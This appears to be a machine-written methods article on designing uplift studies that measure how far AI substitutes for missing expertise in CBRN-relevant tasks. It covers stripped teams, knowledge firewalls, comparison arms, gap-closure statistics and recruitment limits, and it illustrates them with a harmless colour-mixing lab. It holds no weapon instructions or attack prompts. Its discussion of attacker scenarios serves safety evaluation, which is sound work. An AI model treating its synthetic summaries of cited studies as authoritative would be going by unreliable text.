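# Measuring how far AI replaces missing expertise: exercises that leave out a specialty or restrict what experts know

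## What the two designs are meant to measure

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how far an artificial intelligence (AI) system improves what people can do. Researchers give some participants the AI system, leave the others with the tools they would have had anyway, and compare what the two groups produce. Much of the interest comes from security. AI developers have undertaken to find out whether their models would help somebody make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and they mostly have a non-expert in mind, as Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues observe in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). (CBRN stands for the four kinds of weapon.)

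Many attacks need skills from two fields, and a person or small group may be good at one and ignorant of the other, such as a trained biologist who has never planned anything in secret. Gupta and colleagues left people of medium and high skill out of their own experiment, arguing that such people could already plan an attack unaided, so including them would confuse existing ability with help from AI. This is a good reason to exclude people who have every skill the attack needs, but a weaker one for excluding people who have only half of them, because AI might supply the other half.

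To test how far AI replaces missing expertise, researchers can recruit a team with nobody competent in one of the fields, or they can keep the experts and restrict what they may know or see.

### Why the lack of either field can sink a task

A harmless example illustrates both designs. A laboratory wants an automated bench to mix a target colour from four coloured liquids. A robot arm moves the beakers, dispensing stations add the liquids and read the resulting colour, and a program chooses the next mixture to try. The job requires both bench chemistry and software skills. *From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) notes that chemists currently get little training in the coding that such automation requires. *Toward Full Autonomous Laboratory Instrumentation Control with Large Language Models* (Xie, He and Castellanos-Gomez, 2025) describes the same barrier for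 researchers who want to control their own instruments.

Angelopoulos and colleagues gave the colour-mixing job to an AI agent (a system that carries out a series of steps by itself) on a simulated bench. In 33 of 35 trials, it produced a correct procedure at the first attempt. In one of the two failures, the program lacked an import statement, the line that loads a library of ready-made code. A programmer would spot this quickly, but a chemist might take much longer. In the other, the procedure began mixing colours before anything had fetched a beaker, which someone who can't read code could notice by thinking through the steps at the bench. Either mistake stops the experiment, and on real equipment a wrong command can also damage instruments, waste scarce materials or create a hazard, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out.

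How much an AI system improves a group's success rate depends on the expertise the group already has. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group succeeds only if it gets both the chemistry and the software right, and that the two chances are independent, so they multiply. Chemists who get the chemistry right 90% of the time and the software right 10% of the time succeed in 9% of attempts. An AI system that raises their software rate to 60% raises their overall success rate to 54%, a gain of 45 percentage points. A group with equally good chemists and a programmer who gets the software right 90% of the time succeeds in 81% of attempts without AI. The same system leaves that rate unchanged if the programmer ignores its less reliable advice.

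In practice the two chances are not independent, since much of the difficulty lies in combining the fields. Kitchin (2025), in *The Evolving Role of Programming and LLMs*, regards the skill of turning domain knowledge into a working program as the defining feature of conventional laboratory automation. A chemist who hands the programming to an AI system must still explain what the program should do, and may not know which facts about the lab work a programmer would need.

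### Why a team with both kinds of expert cannot answer the question

Security researchers often study attacks with a *red team*, a group of people who play the attacker. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes the members as experts emulating malicious actors. A red team with real experts in both fields is a *full team*, and it is poorly suited to testing whether AI could replace one of them. On the colour bench, the programmer would add the missing import statement, and nobody would record that the AI had failed. Researchers wouldn't learn much from the AI's successes either, because the programmer could have written the same code.

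The lack of a baseline is a further problem. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) criticize red-team reports for rarely measuring what motivated people could do with conventional tools such as web search. But even with a baseline, testing only full teams can't show how far AI replaces missing expertise. Comparing full teams with and without AI shows what AI adds to complete expertise, perhaps speed or a second opinion. That may be useful, but it doesn't show how the chemists would do without the programmer. The full team is still needed for comparison, because its lead over chemists working alone measures the programmer's contribution. Researchers can then calculate the share of that lead that AI makes up, called *gap closure*.

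### The terms

*Uplift* is how much more people achieve with AI than with other available tools. Vaccaro and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues both define it roughly this way, but usage varies, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label because the word implies a gain. That objection is fair because AI can also make no difference or worsen people's results, so measured uplift may be zero or negative.

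The uplift of interest here is *cross-domain uplift*, which comes from AI supplying expertise in a field that people lack. The *retained domain* is the field in which they are competent, and the *missing domain* is the field that the task also needs but that they lack or are not allowed to draw on. On the colour bench, chemistry is retained and software is missing. The roles could be reversed by testing programmers who have never handled a pipette, but there is no reason to expect the same result. When Gupta and colleagues had specialists grade the science and the practical organisation of attack plans separately, AI often affected the two differently. In the chemical scenario they detected no scientific uplift, while the operational side of plans revised with AI came near the threshold for a material gain. However, their participants were novices in the science and did not have to meet any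 standard of operational skill, so these results do not show what AI would do for somebody strong in one field and weak in the other.

A *cell* is one small team working independently, and it counts as one observation. Three chemists in the same cell share ideas and mistakes, so counting them as three results would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

*Tacit knowledge* is know-how that people gain by practice and contact and cannot fully write down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi remarked that "we can know more than we can tell". *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for sharing such knowledge within organisations, illustrates this with the memory of past failures and unrecorded rules of thumb. Tacit knowledge complicates both designs. An AI system that learned from text may not be able to pass on what nobody wrote down, so a team without experts may stay stuck where an expert would not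 notice a difficulty. In the other design, researchers ask experts to set their knowledge aside, but experts can hardly do this with knowledge they could not list.

### The two designs on the colour bench

A *stripped team* is one that researchers recruit without anyone competent in the missing domain. For the colour bench, they would recruit working chemists who have never learned to program, sort them into cells, and randomly assign each cell to work with or without AI. Every cell would have search engines and the instrument makers' manuals. A few full teams, each with a programmer, would do the same job for comparison.

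A *knowledge firewall* is a set of rules that limits experts to the information a single-domain attacker would have. Here researchers would recruit chemists who program well and tell them to work as if they could not program. The rules might require every line of code to come from the AI system or a permitted manual, forbid participants to repair code from memory, and require them to submit all requests for test runs through the organisers by a recorded route (a *request channel*). The cells without AI would work under the same rules.

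Both names are descriptive labels, and the studies use other terms. Gupta and colleagues write of "non-subject matter experts". Mouton and colleagues used the names "crimson" and "black" for cells that lacked some of the relevant experience. The Nth Country Experiment, an American exercise of the 1960s in which young physicists tried to design a nuclear weapon from unclassified sources, took place well before any of these terms were in use.

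### What each design gives up

A major advantage of a stripped team is that it does not depend on its members' honesty or self-control, since chemists who cannot program cannot let programming knowledge slip into the work. But people who never learned to program also differ from people who did in other ways. They may have less patience with error messages, less practice in breaking a problem into parts, or less experience with AI systems. If stripped teams are randomly assigned to work with or without AI, these traits should be about equally common in both groups, which protects the comparison between them. Random assignment does not protect the comparison with full teams. If the chemists fall short of a full team, researchers cannot easily tell how much of the shortfall comes from the missing knowledge and how much from these other traits. A real attacker with no software skills might be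 unusually methodical and stubborn, and then the exercise would understate what AI could do for that attacker.

The firewall largely avoids this problem, since the same sort of people can work with and without the restriction, but it cannot remove the knowledge from their heads. Xie and colleagues, for example, got working instrument code out of ChatGPT by asking for very simple code first, one step at a time, with a halt after each step so that the user could confirm that it worked. They recommend the method for people with little programming experience, and it suits them because they can see whether a motorised stage has moved without understanding the code that moved it. But testing in small steps is also an old habit of programmers. A firewalled expert who types the same request breaks no rule, and the AI writes every line of the resulting code. Yet the AI has supplied only part of the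 missing expertise, and a record of where the code came from would not include the part that came from the expert's own knowledge of how to program.

Such lapses could bias the result in either direction. If experts use the restricted knowledge whether or not they have AI, the cells without AI do too well and the measured uplift shrinks. If the knowledge mainly helps them ask the AI better questions and reject its bad answers sooner, only the cells with AI benefit, and the uplift looks larger than it should.

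### Three questions to carry forward

Any result from either design depends on the answers to three questions:

1. Is the knowledge really absent?
2. Did AI supply it?
3. Does the result hold for real attackers?

They correspond loosely to distinctions that experimenters in other fields have long used. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adapts these to AI: construct validity (whether a study measures what it is meant to measure), internal validity (whether the supposed cause produced the effect) and external validity (whether the finding holds for other people and settings). The fit is loosest for absence, because the guidelines apply construct validity to the choice of outcome measure, whereas the doubt here is about who is on the team.

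Expertise can be absent to different degrees. A chemist who has shared an office with programmers for ten years may be unable to write a loop but still know what a driver is, which error messages matter and whom to ask. That knowledge helps a good deal when the task is mostly asking an AI system questions. With firewalled experts, the risk is *leakage*, meaning missing-domain knowledge that reaches the work from participants or staff rather than from AI or permitted sources.

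Even when participants know nothing of the missing domain, their success may not be due to the AI alone. The agent that Angelopoulos and colleagues tested received full specifications of the laboratory's devices and tasks, and a validation program checked its work and returned errors for correction. Software engineers had built all of this beforehand. A chemist's success with this agent would therefore depend partly on the engineers' work, and an attacker without such a platform might do less well. Kitchin makes the related point that AI models lack information about a laboratory's own software until somebody provides it. Organisers who prepare a helpful information pack can therefore do part of the missing expert's job. The opposite error occurs when participants in the cells without AI use it anyway, which raises the baseline and hides a real gain.

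Real attackers differ from the participants in these exercises in ways that could make their task easier or harder. Gupta and colleagues gave participants six hours for a first plan and warned graders that an actual adversary might have weeks or months. More time could help an attacker learn the missing field without AI or get more out of the AI, and it is hard to predict which effect would be larger. Nobody carried out those plans, though, and forgetting a beaker on a simulated bench has no physical consequences. A real attacker's mistakes can waste materials or cause injuries, and the attacker also risks discovery. A stripped-team result from the colour bench would be evidence about chemists who cannot program, using a particular AI system on a particular task. Anyone applying it to a terrorist cell would have to justify separately the change in people, AI system and task.

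## Choosing the comparison groups and calculating the result

Evidence that AI supplied the missing expertise has to come from differences between groups. A complete exercise has five groups, or *arms*. Stripped teams work without AI (S0) or with it (S1), full teams work without AI (F0) or with it (F1), and in the fifth arm the AI system attempts the task alone. S0, S1, F0 and F1 also stand for the average scores in those arms. On the colour bench, the programmer in a full team should replace one of the chemists, because a larger team would also benefit from having an extra person.

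The same labels apply to a knowledge firewall, where S0 and S1 are experts who obey the restrictions and F0 and F1 are similar experts who work without them. Organisers can randomly assign a single pool of experts to all four arms.

### What is lost without each arm

Without S0, researchers cannot calculate uplift. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot that had no S0. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, randomly gave participants either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and eight hours to speed up a program for training AI models. This design can show which model helps more, but not how much either helps compared with working without AI. Mouton and colleagues' crimson and black cells also had no counterparts working without AI.

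Studies always include S1, because it is the arm under test, but F0 is easier to omit. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 novices received safety training and instruction in using AI, then worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks, some with AI and some with only the internet. Comparing the two groups gives a direct estimate of uplift. But no experts did the same work, so the trial did not measure how far the novices were from competence. A gain of one point might be nearly everything an expert would have added, or a small part of it.

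Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, came closer to the full set of comparison groups. They tested novices with and without AI, AI models alone and, on four sets of questions, experts without AI. Their participants were novices rather than specialists in a neighbouring field, but the calculation is the same. They did not test experts with AI, the equivalent of F1. When novices with AI outscored the experts, the study therefore could not show whether AI would have raised the experts' scores by just as much, which would have kept the experts ahead. Researchers may be tempted to leave out F1 because full teams are expensive, and METR's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* (2026) notes that expert teams are harder to recruit than novices.

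Vaccaro and colleagues say that any uplift study needs to test people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. Without the AI-alone condition, a participant who only copies out the model's answer looks like a capable user. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, Zhang and colleagues' novices with AI scored 0.413 on average and the models alone 0.411, so the novices added next to nothing. On a test of molecular biology, the best model alone scored 0.492 and novices with AI only 0.253, which suggests that the novices often failed to get, or to accept, the model's best answer. Novices with AI outscored the best model alone on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields (0.278 against 0.211). However, a few participants had found some of those questions posted online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on that test early.

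In a cross-domain exercise, the AI-only arm also shows whether the participants' own expertise matters. The agent that Angelopoulos and colleagues tested on the colour bench rarely failed even by itself. Chemists using it could hardly do better, and their success would be little evidence that their chemistry expertise helped, because anybody with access to the agent might do as well.

### The formulas

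Four quantities summarise the arms:

- Uplift = S1 − S0
- Gap = F0 − S0
- Gap closure = (S1 − S0) / (F0 − S0)
- Contrast = (S1 − S0) − (F1 − F0)

A gap closure of 0 means that AI did not change how well the stripped teams performed, and 1 means that stripped teams with AI performed as well as full teams without it. A negative value normally means that AI made the stripped teams perform worse.

Other fields use the same fraction. In machine learning, *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes "performance gap recovered", a measure introduced by Burns and colleagues in 2023. It is the share of the performance gap between a weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers that is closed when the strong model is trained on the weak model's answers instead. When medical researchers test a new drug alongside an established drug and a placebo, they similarly ask how much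 of the established drug's effect the new one preserves. *Single-stage, three-arm, adaptive test strategies for non-inferiority trials with an unstable reference* (2021) gives examples in which the new drug may fall short of the established drug by at most half of the established drug's past advantage over placebo. If the established drug still works as well as it used to, this requires a closure of at least 0.5.

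Vaccaro and colleagues prefer to divide S1 by S0. This ratio is easy to explain (a value of 5 means people scored five times as high with AI) and does not require experts. If unaided people score zero, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that AI has made a new capability possible. But the ratio depends on where the scoring scale starts. Scores of 2 and 3 on a scale that starts at 1 give a ratio of 1.5. If the same scale started at 0, the scores would be 1 and 2, and the ratio would be 2. Gap closure is the same on both scales because the extra point cancels out of both differences.

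AI may help any team, for instance by catching arithmetic errors or organizing a plan, so the stripped team's uplift includes this general help. Subtracting the full team's uplift removes it, and the remainder should reflect how far AI fills in for the missing specialty. The subtraction is only approximate, because AI may also help the full team's specialist. If the stripped team lacks a programmer, for example, AI may still help the full team's programmer write better code, and the subtraction then removes some of the help it is meant to isolate.

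The contrast also assumes that general help adds the same number of points to every team, which is false if success requires getting several things right. In the earlier invented example, chemists alone succeed in 9% of attempts and full teams in 81%. Suppose that AI improves only the chemistry, from 90% to 99% in every team. The success rates rise to 9.9% and 89.1%, so the contrast is −7.2 percentage points, although AI has not changed anybody's software. The two gains are identical when measured as ratios. Researchers should decide before the exercise whether differences or ratios suit the task. They should also check that full teams without AI do not already score so high that they have little room to improve.

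### A worked example

Suppose independent graders score each cell's work, and the average scores are S0 = 2.0, S1 = 3.0, F0 = 4.0 and F1 = 4.6. Each average has a standard error of 0.25, which is roughly how much it would vary if researchers repeated the exercise with new cells. The standard error of the difference between two separate arms is √(0.25² + 0.25²), or about 0.35. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

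| Quantity | Calculation | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift | 3.0 − 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.3 to 1.7 |
| Gap | 4.0 − 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.35 | 1.3 to 2.7 |
| Gap closure | 1.0 / 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Full teams' gain from AI | 4.6 − 4.0 | 0.6 | 0.35 | −0.1 to 1.3 |
| Contrast | 1.0 − 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.50 | −0.6 to 1.4 |

The standard error of the closure comes from the *delta method*, which is based on how much a small change in each average would change the ratio. A small rise in S1 raises closure by half as much, while a small rise in F0 or S0 lowers it by a quarter as much. Multiplying these rates by each average's standard error of 0.25 gives 0.125 for S1 and 0.0625 each for F0 and S0. The standard error of the closure is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 0.15.

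S0 appears in both differences, so their errors are correlated. If the stripped cells without AI happen to perform unusually badly, uplift and gap both come out too large, and the errors partly cancel in the ratio. Treating the two differences as independent would give a standard error of about 0.20 and an interval of 0.1 to 0.9, which is wider than it should be.

In this example, AI closed somewhere between a fifth and four fifths of the full team's lead, which is imprecise but rules out both no replacement and complete replacement. The contrast is much less informative, because its interval is consistent with AI helping full teams hardly at all or just as much as it helps stripped teams. It would be premature to say that AI supplied half of the missing expertise, since some of the improvement may be help that any team would have received. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled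 Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that testing this kind of difference between differences takes about four times the sample of a simple comparison.

Reporting that the contrast is zero would be equally wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing for such cases. Researchers state beforehand which effects would be too small to matter, then check whether the whole interval falls within that range. An interval from −0.6 to 1.4 would pass only if the researchers had counted an effect larger than the uplift as too small to matter.

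### Small gaps and closures above 1

Dividing by a small and uncertain number gives an erratic result. Suppose full teams averaged only 2.5 and stripped teams with AI 2.25, with the other figures unchanged. Closure is still 0.5, but its standard error is about 0.6 and the interval runs from −0.7 to 1.7. Even that interval is untrustworthy, since *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) found in simulations that delta-method intervals can fail to achieve their stated reliability when the average in the denominator is close to zero.

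Fieller's method is better. For each possible closure c, the analyst checks whether S1 − S0 differs detectably from c times F0 − S0, and keeps every c for which it does not. In the main example this gives 0.18 to 0.82, almost the same as the delta method. In the example with the small gap, it keeps every value of c. *Ratios* (2007) explains that Fieller limits become unbounded when the denominator is not significantly different from zero, and here the gap is 0.5 with a standard error of 0.35. The unbounded result is appropriate because the data contain almost no information about closure. With these standard errors, the gap would have to exceed about 0.7 for the method to give finite limits.

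The ratio can also mislead when uplift and gap are both negative. If S0 were 3.0, S1 2.8 and F0 2.6, closure would again be 0.5, although the AI made the stripped teams do worse and the full teams did worse still. Researchers should therefore publish uplift and gap next to the ratio, and decide in advance how small a gap makes the ratio not worth reporting.

A small gap may also mean that the exercise failed. *Single-stage, three-arm, adaptive test strategies* points out that a new drug can easily appear as good as the established one if neither has any effect in the trial. Researchers guard against this by including a placebo arm, which shows whether the trial can detect a real effect. *Simultaneous confidence intervals for an extended Koch-Röhmel design in three-arm non-inferiority trials* (2022) calls this ability *assay sensitivity*. In a stripped-team exercise, comparing F0 with S0 serves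 the same purpose. If a programmer makes no difference to the score, either the task did not need one or the graders could not see what the programmer contributed. In either case, matching a full team's score would not show that AI had replaced the programmer's expertise.

Closure can exceed 1 because the full team without AI is a point of comparison, not an upper limit. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports a machine learning example in which the weak model scored 11.4%, the supposed ceiling was 19.6%, and the best new method reached 21.8%, closing 127% of the gap. Because the gap was only 8.2 points wide, each point of accuracy added about 12 percentage points to closure.

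Zhang and colleagues' results also imply closures above 1, meaning that novices with AI outscored experts. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 0.051 without AI and 0.277 with it, against 0.222 for experts, which gives a closure of 1.3. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the scores were 0.104, 0.413 and 0.310, which gives 1.5. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, whereas the novices had ample time, up to 13 hours on the most involved tasks. With more time, the experts might have scored higher, which would have lowered the closures. The models scored well on these tests on their own, so the time difference probably doesn't explain the whole result. An exercise meant to produce a closure figure should give every arm the same hours and the same tools apart from AI.

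### Separate groups or the same people twice

The calculations so far assume that different cells work with and without AI. In a *crossover*, the same people do both. Gupta and colleagues used both methods. In their chemical scenario, 45 people wrote a plan without AI on the first day and revised it with AI on the second, 47 planned only without AI, and another 45 had AI from the start. The researchers measured what they call *generative uplift*, or help in making a plan from scratch, by comparing the plans of people who had AI from the start with all the first-day plans made without it. They measured *revisionist uplift*, or help in improving an existing plan, by comparing the crossover group's second-day plans with its first-day plans.

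A crossover is useful when cells are scarce, because a strong cell is strong on both days and its strength cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. In the worked example, uplift measured on separate groups had a standard error of 0.35. If the same cells had produced both averages, with a correlation of 0.6 between their two scores, the standard error would have been 0.22 with half as many cells.

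However, by the second day people have also read the scenario, searched the web and had a night to think. Gupta and colleagues' control group did not come back for a second day, so their revisionist figure combines the effect of AI with that of extra time and practice. Researchers can separate the two effects by having some cells return without AI and subtracting their improvement. If cells that gain access to AI improve by 1.0 and cells that continue without it improve by 0.4, the effect of AI on revision is 0.6.

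Learning during the exercise matters a good deal for stripped teams. Chemists who spend a day failing to make a robot arm move will learn some robotics vocabulary, so they can ask the AI much better questions on the second day. They may also be attached to a bad design by then. Gupta and colleagues found that, in at least one type of weapon scenario, generative and revisionist uplift were both significant, but one was positive and the other negative. They concluded that creating and refining a plan are different abilities. That is plausible, but without a returning control group, practice or fatigue could explain part of the difference.

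Having half of the cells start with AI does not solve the problem, because a team cannot unlearn what an AI system has explained to it, whereas researchers in a drug trial can wait for a medicine to leave the body. The team would do better in its later work without AI than it otherwise would have, so the measured uplift would be too small. Giving people a new problem each time helps somewhat, though general lessons about how to approach such problems can still carry over. Zhang and colleagues had ten participants without a science background alternate between AI and no AI on successive questions, while 47 people with scientific training, who typically did one long coding task each, stayed in a single condition.

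Separate groups are better for measuring gap closure. Full teams start the task afresh, so stripped teams should too, and an attacker who had AI would presumably use it from the beginning. A crossover with a returning control group is better suited to studying people who already have a plan and then gain access to AI.

### Assigning teams and fixing the outcome

Since the cell is the unit of observation, organisers should randomly assign whole cells. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends measuring people's expertise and their skill with AI beforehand, sorting them into similar groups and, in studies with fewer than 500 participants, randomising in small blocks within each group. These steps matter most when there are few cells, because chance could easily put all the practised AI users in one arm. In a stripped-team exercise, organisers would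 sort and randomise stripped and full cells separately. They should also analyse every cell in its assigned arm, even if a cell given AI hardly used it. Cells that ignore the AI may differ from the others in skill or confidence, so leaving them out could bias the comparison.

The guidelines also call for a single main outcome, chosen before anyone sees the data. Researchers disagree about how strong the evidence should be. *Principles and Guidelines* proposes a p-value below 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, on the ground that false positives in a young field set bad precedents. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if AI had no effect. Vaccaro and colleagues consider missing a dangerous model worse than a false alarm. They therefore keep the conventional 0.05 and ask for enough participants to give a 95% chance of detecting the smallest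 effect that would matter for safety. They also worry that strict corrections for testing many outcomes can hide real risks. Gupta and colleagues used such a correction, the Bonferroni method, which divides the threshold by the number of tests.

The uplift of 1.0 in the worked example has a p-value of about 0.0047. It is significant at 0.05 and barely significant at 0.005, but not after a Bonferroni correction for 20 outcomes, which lowers the 0.05 threshold to 0.0025. For a decision about releasing a model, Vaccaro and colleagues have the better argument about which error is worse. Whichever threshold is used, the interval of 0.3 to 1.7 is more useful to decision-makers than a pass or a fail.

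Gupta and colleagues' full rule was stricter still. They counted uplift as material only if generative and revisionist uplift were both statistically significant on the same measure and each amounted to at least 10% of its range. This protects well against chance results. But an attacker needs only one kind of help, and the rule could find no material uplift from a model that is very good at starting plans but useless at improving them.

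*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects formal hypothesis testing for uplift studies. After taking volunteers through a trial protocol, the paper concluded that such studies should describe how AI changes people's behaviour, partly because regulators and designers do not currently need a single go or no-go answer. Description is valuable, and it may be all that the data can support in an exercise with a handful of cells. But some developers do make go or no-go decisions. Gupta and colleagues' findings on radiological weapons led Amazon to retrain its model and retest it before wider release, and a retest needs a threshold to determine whether the model passes.

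### Choosing what the teams without AI may use

Uplift depends as much on the tools in S0 as on the AI in S1. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) describes uplift as relative to a "status quo", but researchers still have to decide what that is. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies. Some allowed the control group only basic internet search, while others gave it human experts or other software. A control group with a human expert in the missing domain would be close to a full team, so using it as S0 would make both the uplift and the gap look small.

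Even a web search now includes AI unless somebody prevents it. Zhang and colleagues told their control group to use a search view without Google's AI summaries. Keeping people away from all AI is harder. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested restricted laptops, separate schedules for the two groups, and an amnesty after the study, in which participants could admit without penalty that they had used AI so that researchers could exclude their data. Some people may refuse to take part rather than work without AI. In a study that randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each task a software developer proposed, METR (2026) found that reluctance to work without AI was biasing the comparison. If the most committed AI users stay away, the people who remain may be those whom AI helps least.

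The right baseline also depends on the decision. S0 must have no AI if the exercise is to measure how far AI replaces missing expertise. A developer deciding whether to release a new model has the narrower question of how much it adds to an older model that people can already use, so the exercise also needs a stripped arm with the older model. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees compared the risk of using only the older model as the baseline to boiling a frog. If each of five successive models adds 0.2 points to its predecessor's score, no single release looks alarming, but together they add a full point, half of the gap in the worked example. An arm without any AI, repeated on the same task, would show the total.

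## Recruiting a team that lacks one specialty

The stripped arms measure replacement only if the people in them lack expertise in the missing domain and are competent in the retained one. Recruiters therefore need a *floor*, the least a participant must know about a domain, and a *ceiling*, the most a participant may know. In a stripped team, the floor applies to the retained domain and the ceiling to the missing one. For the colour bench, recruiters might require two years of laboratory work and turn away anybody who has written more than a few lines of code.

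### Where to set the limits

A ceiling on participants' expertise should cover the kind of knowledge that the task needs. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports an eight-week laboratory trial that admitted only people with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of certain standard techniques. The trial set no limit on book knowledge, and half of the participants came from biological fields. That ceiling suited a trial of practical work, but it would be a poor one for a written planning exercise, because a biology student with no hands-on experience may already have much of the knowledge the team is meant to lack.

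Experience in neighbouring fields is harder to handle. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes an experiment that needed novice mathematics tutors. The researchers recruited through Prolific, a website for finding paid participants. They used its employment filter to exclude teachers and screened out anyone who had tutored mathematics. They admitted people who had tutored other subjects, but recorded this experience and adjusted for it in the analysis. This compromise is sensible because every further exclusion shrinks the pool and makes the remaining recruits less typical. Recruiters for the colour bench might likewise admit chemists who use spreadsheet formulas and record how much each chemist uses them.

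The limit on recruits' skill can change the result. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, tested 157 people in several tiers of skill, half of them with AI. On the easiest exercise, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among participants with a technical background. The estimates were generally not statistically significant, so they only suggest a difference between the groups. If the difference is real, a supposedly unskilled group in which half the members had a technical background would show an uplift of about 11.5 points, and the researchers would understate the uplift for true novices.

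The novices in that study gained most on the first questions of each exercise. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as help with getting started, through some mix of basic skills and motivation. Participants who already know the basics would not need this help, so recruiting people with even a little knowledge of the missing domain could hide much of the effect.

### Amazon's floors and ceilings

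The most detailed published example of such limits comes from Gupta and colleagues, who tested an Amazon model before its release. They set separate limits for each type of weapon:

| Scenario | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | One college-level course in chemistry or a related subject | An unfinished major or minor in chemistry or a related field, or equivalent experience |
| Biological | One college-level course in microbiology, cell biology or a similar subject | An unfinished major or minor in biology or a related field, or equivalent experience |
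| Radiological | One college-level course that dealt with radiation | An unfinished major or minor in physics or a related field, including some radiation or nuclear coursework |
| Nuclear | None | Two courses in nuclear science |

Both limits apply to the science, the field in which the participants were supposed to lack expertise. Gupta and colleagues wanted a minimum because people with no technical education could not act on the AI's instructions and would face too many other obstacles to pose much of a threat. They dropped the minimum for the nuclear scenario, which was about obtaining and smuggling material, because ordinary courses do not teach those skills.

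The argument for requiring a minimum scientific background is weaker in an exercise that leaves out a specialty, because the exercise should also test whether AI can supply what an introductory course teaches. It would be better to admit people who have never taken such a course, record who has, and compare the two groups.

Gupta and colleagues give two reasons for the ceiling. One, mentioned earlier, is that experts' existing ability would inflate the measured effect. This is doubtful in a study with a control group, because expertise that is equally common in both groups cancels out of the comparison. Experts may also have less room to improve, so including them could just as well shrink the uplift. The other, stronger reason is that developers' safety policies mostly focus on whether AI enables people who could not otherwise pose a credible threat.

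The limit on participants' prior training was also rather high. A student one month away from a chemistry degree could take part alongside someone who had taken a single advanced course at school. If AI helped one of them greatly and the other hardly at all, the average effect would not be accurate for either.

Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people through professors, mailing lists and social media. More than 2,000 registered, and the study ended with 527 usable participants, about one for every 13 invitations. (The group sizes in the paper's results add up to 531, but the difference does not affect the conclusions.) Staff checked each registrant's answers to a survey about degrees, courses and experience with language models, then assigned people to work alone on scenarios that fitted their backgrounds.

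Each scenario had the same three groups as the chemical one described earlier, with 35 to 49 members in each. The organisers tried to give all three a similar mix of experience with language models.

Two technical experts and two operational experts scored each plan without knowing whether AI had contributed. The technical experts judged the accuracy and completeness of the science and its chance of success. The operational experts judged whether the attacker would avoid being caught and could carry out the non-scientific parts. If two experts in the same field disagreed widely, the organisers called in a third. The paper gives the number of experts as 67 in one place, but elsewhere lists 46 technical and 32 operational experts, a total of 78. The higher total probably includes some people twice, because the paper notes that the 11 radiological and 11 nuclear experts were largely the same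 people. If all 11 were, the total is 67.

The decision rule had several parts. The main one was the test for material uplift described earlier. Gupta and colleagues also required that:

- experts rate the AI's instruction as expert-level in at least 10% of cases
- the AI give technical instructions in more than 70% of the plans made with it
- the plans' estimated chances of success exceed thresholds based on past incidents.

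Only the radiological scenario met every condition, and it was the only one with material uplift.

The chemical result is more instructive about cross-domain uplift. Experts rated the AI's instruction as expert-level in 69% of chemical cases, compared with 68% in the radiological scenario. Yet only the operational side of the chemical plans came near the threshold; the science did not. An AI system may therefore have expert knowledge that does not reach the finished work, because people fail to ask for it, recognise it or use it. A single overall score would have hidden the difference between the operational and scientific parts, so an exercise that leaves out a specialty also needs a separate score for that specialty.

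Gupta and colleagues conclude that uplift depends on the type of weapon, but some of the difference between scenarios could come from the recruits rather than the model. The radiological participants had all studied radiation, while the nuclear participants needed no scientific background. The tasks also differed, as the nuclear participants planned a smuggling operation with ten times the budget.

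To turn this study into a stripped-team exercise, recruiters would have to add a minimum for operational experience, such as several years of relevant professional work, while keeping the limit on scientific expertise. For the reverse case, they would recruit trained scientists and limit their operational experience.

### Checking what recruits know

Many studies rely on participants' own reports of what they know. Zhang and colleagues classed participants as biology novices from the backgrounds they reported. Their ten "non-STEM" participants included graduates in English and film, but also two people who had studied computing and one whose master's degree concentrated on neuroscience. These backgrounds don't amount to expertise in virology, but they show how varied a group labeled "non-STEM" can be. A computing background would matter a great deal if software were the missing specialty.

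A test is better evidence than a questionnaire, at least for showing that someone has a minimum level of knowledge. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) describes a quiz of five multiple-choice questions on machine learning, used to screen participants for an experiment on chatbots that flatter their users. Participants also stated how confident they were in each answer, which helps separate knowledge from lucky guesses.

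Quizzes work less well for enforcing a ceiling on what applicants know, because pretending to be ignorant is easy and a paid study gives people a reason to do it. On a five-question quiz with four options per question, someone who guesses at random will get every answer wrong about 24% of the time, so a score of zero doesn't show that an applicant was pretending. With 20 questions, this happens only about 0.3% of the time, so a zero suggests that the applicant recognised the correct answers and avoided them. A careful cheat would avoid suspicion by getting a few right.

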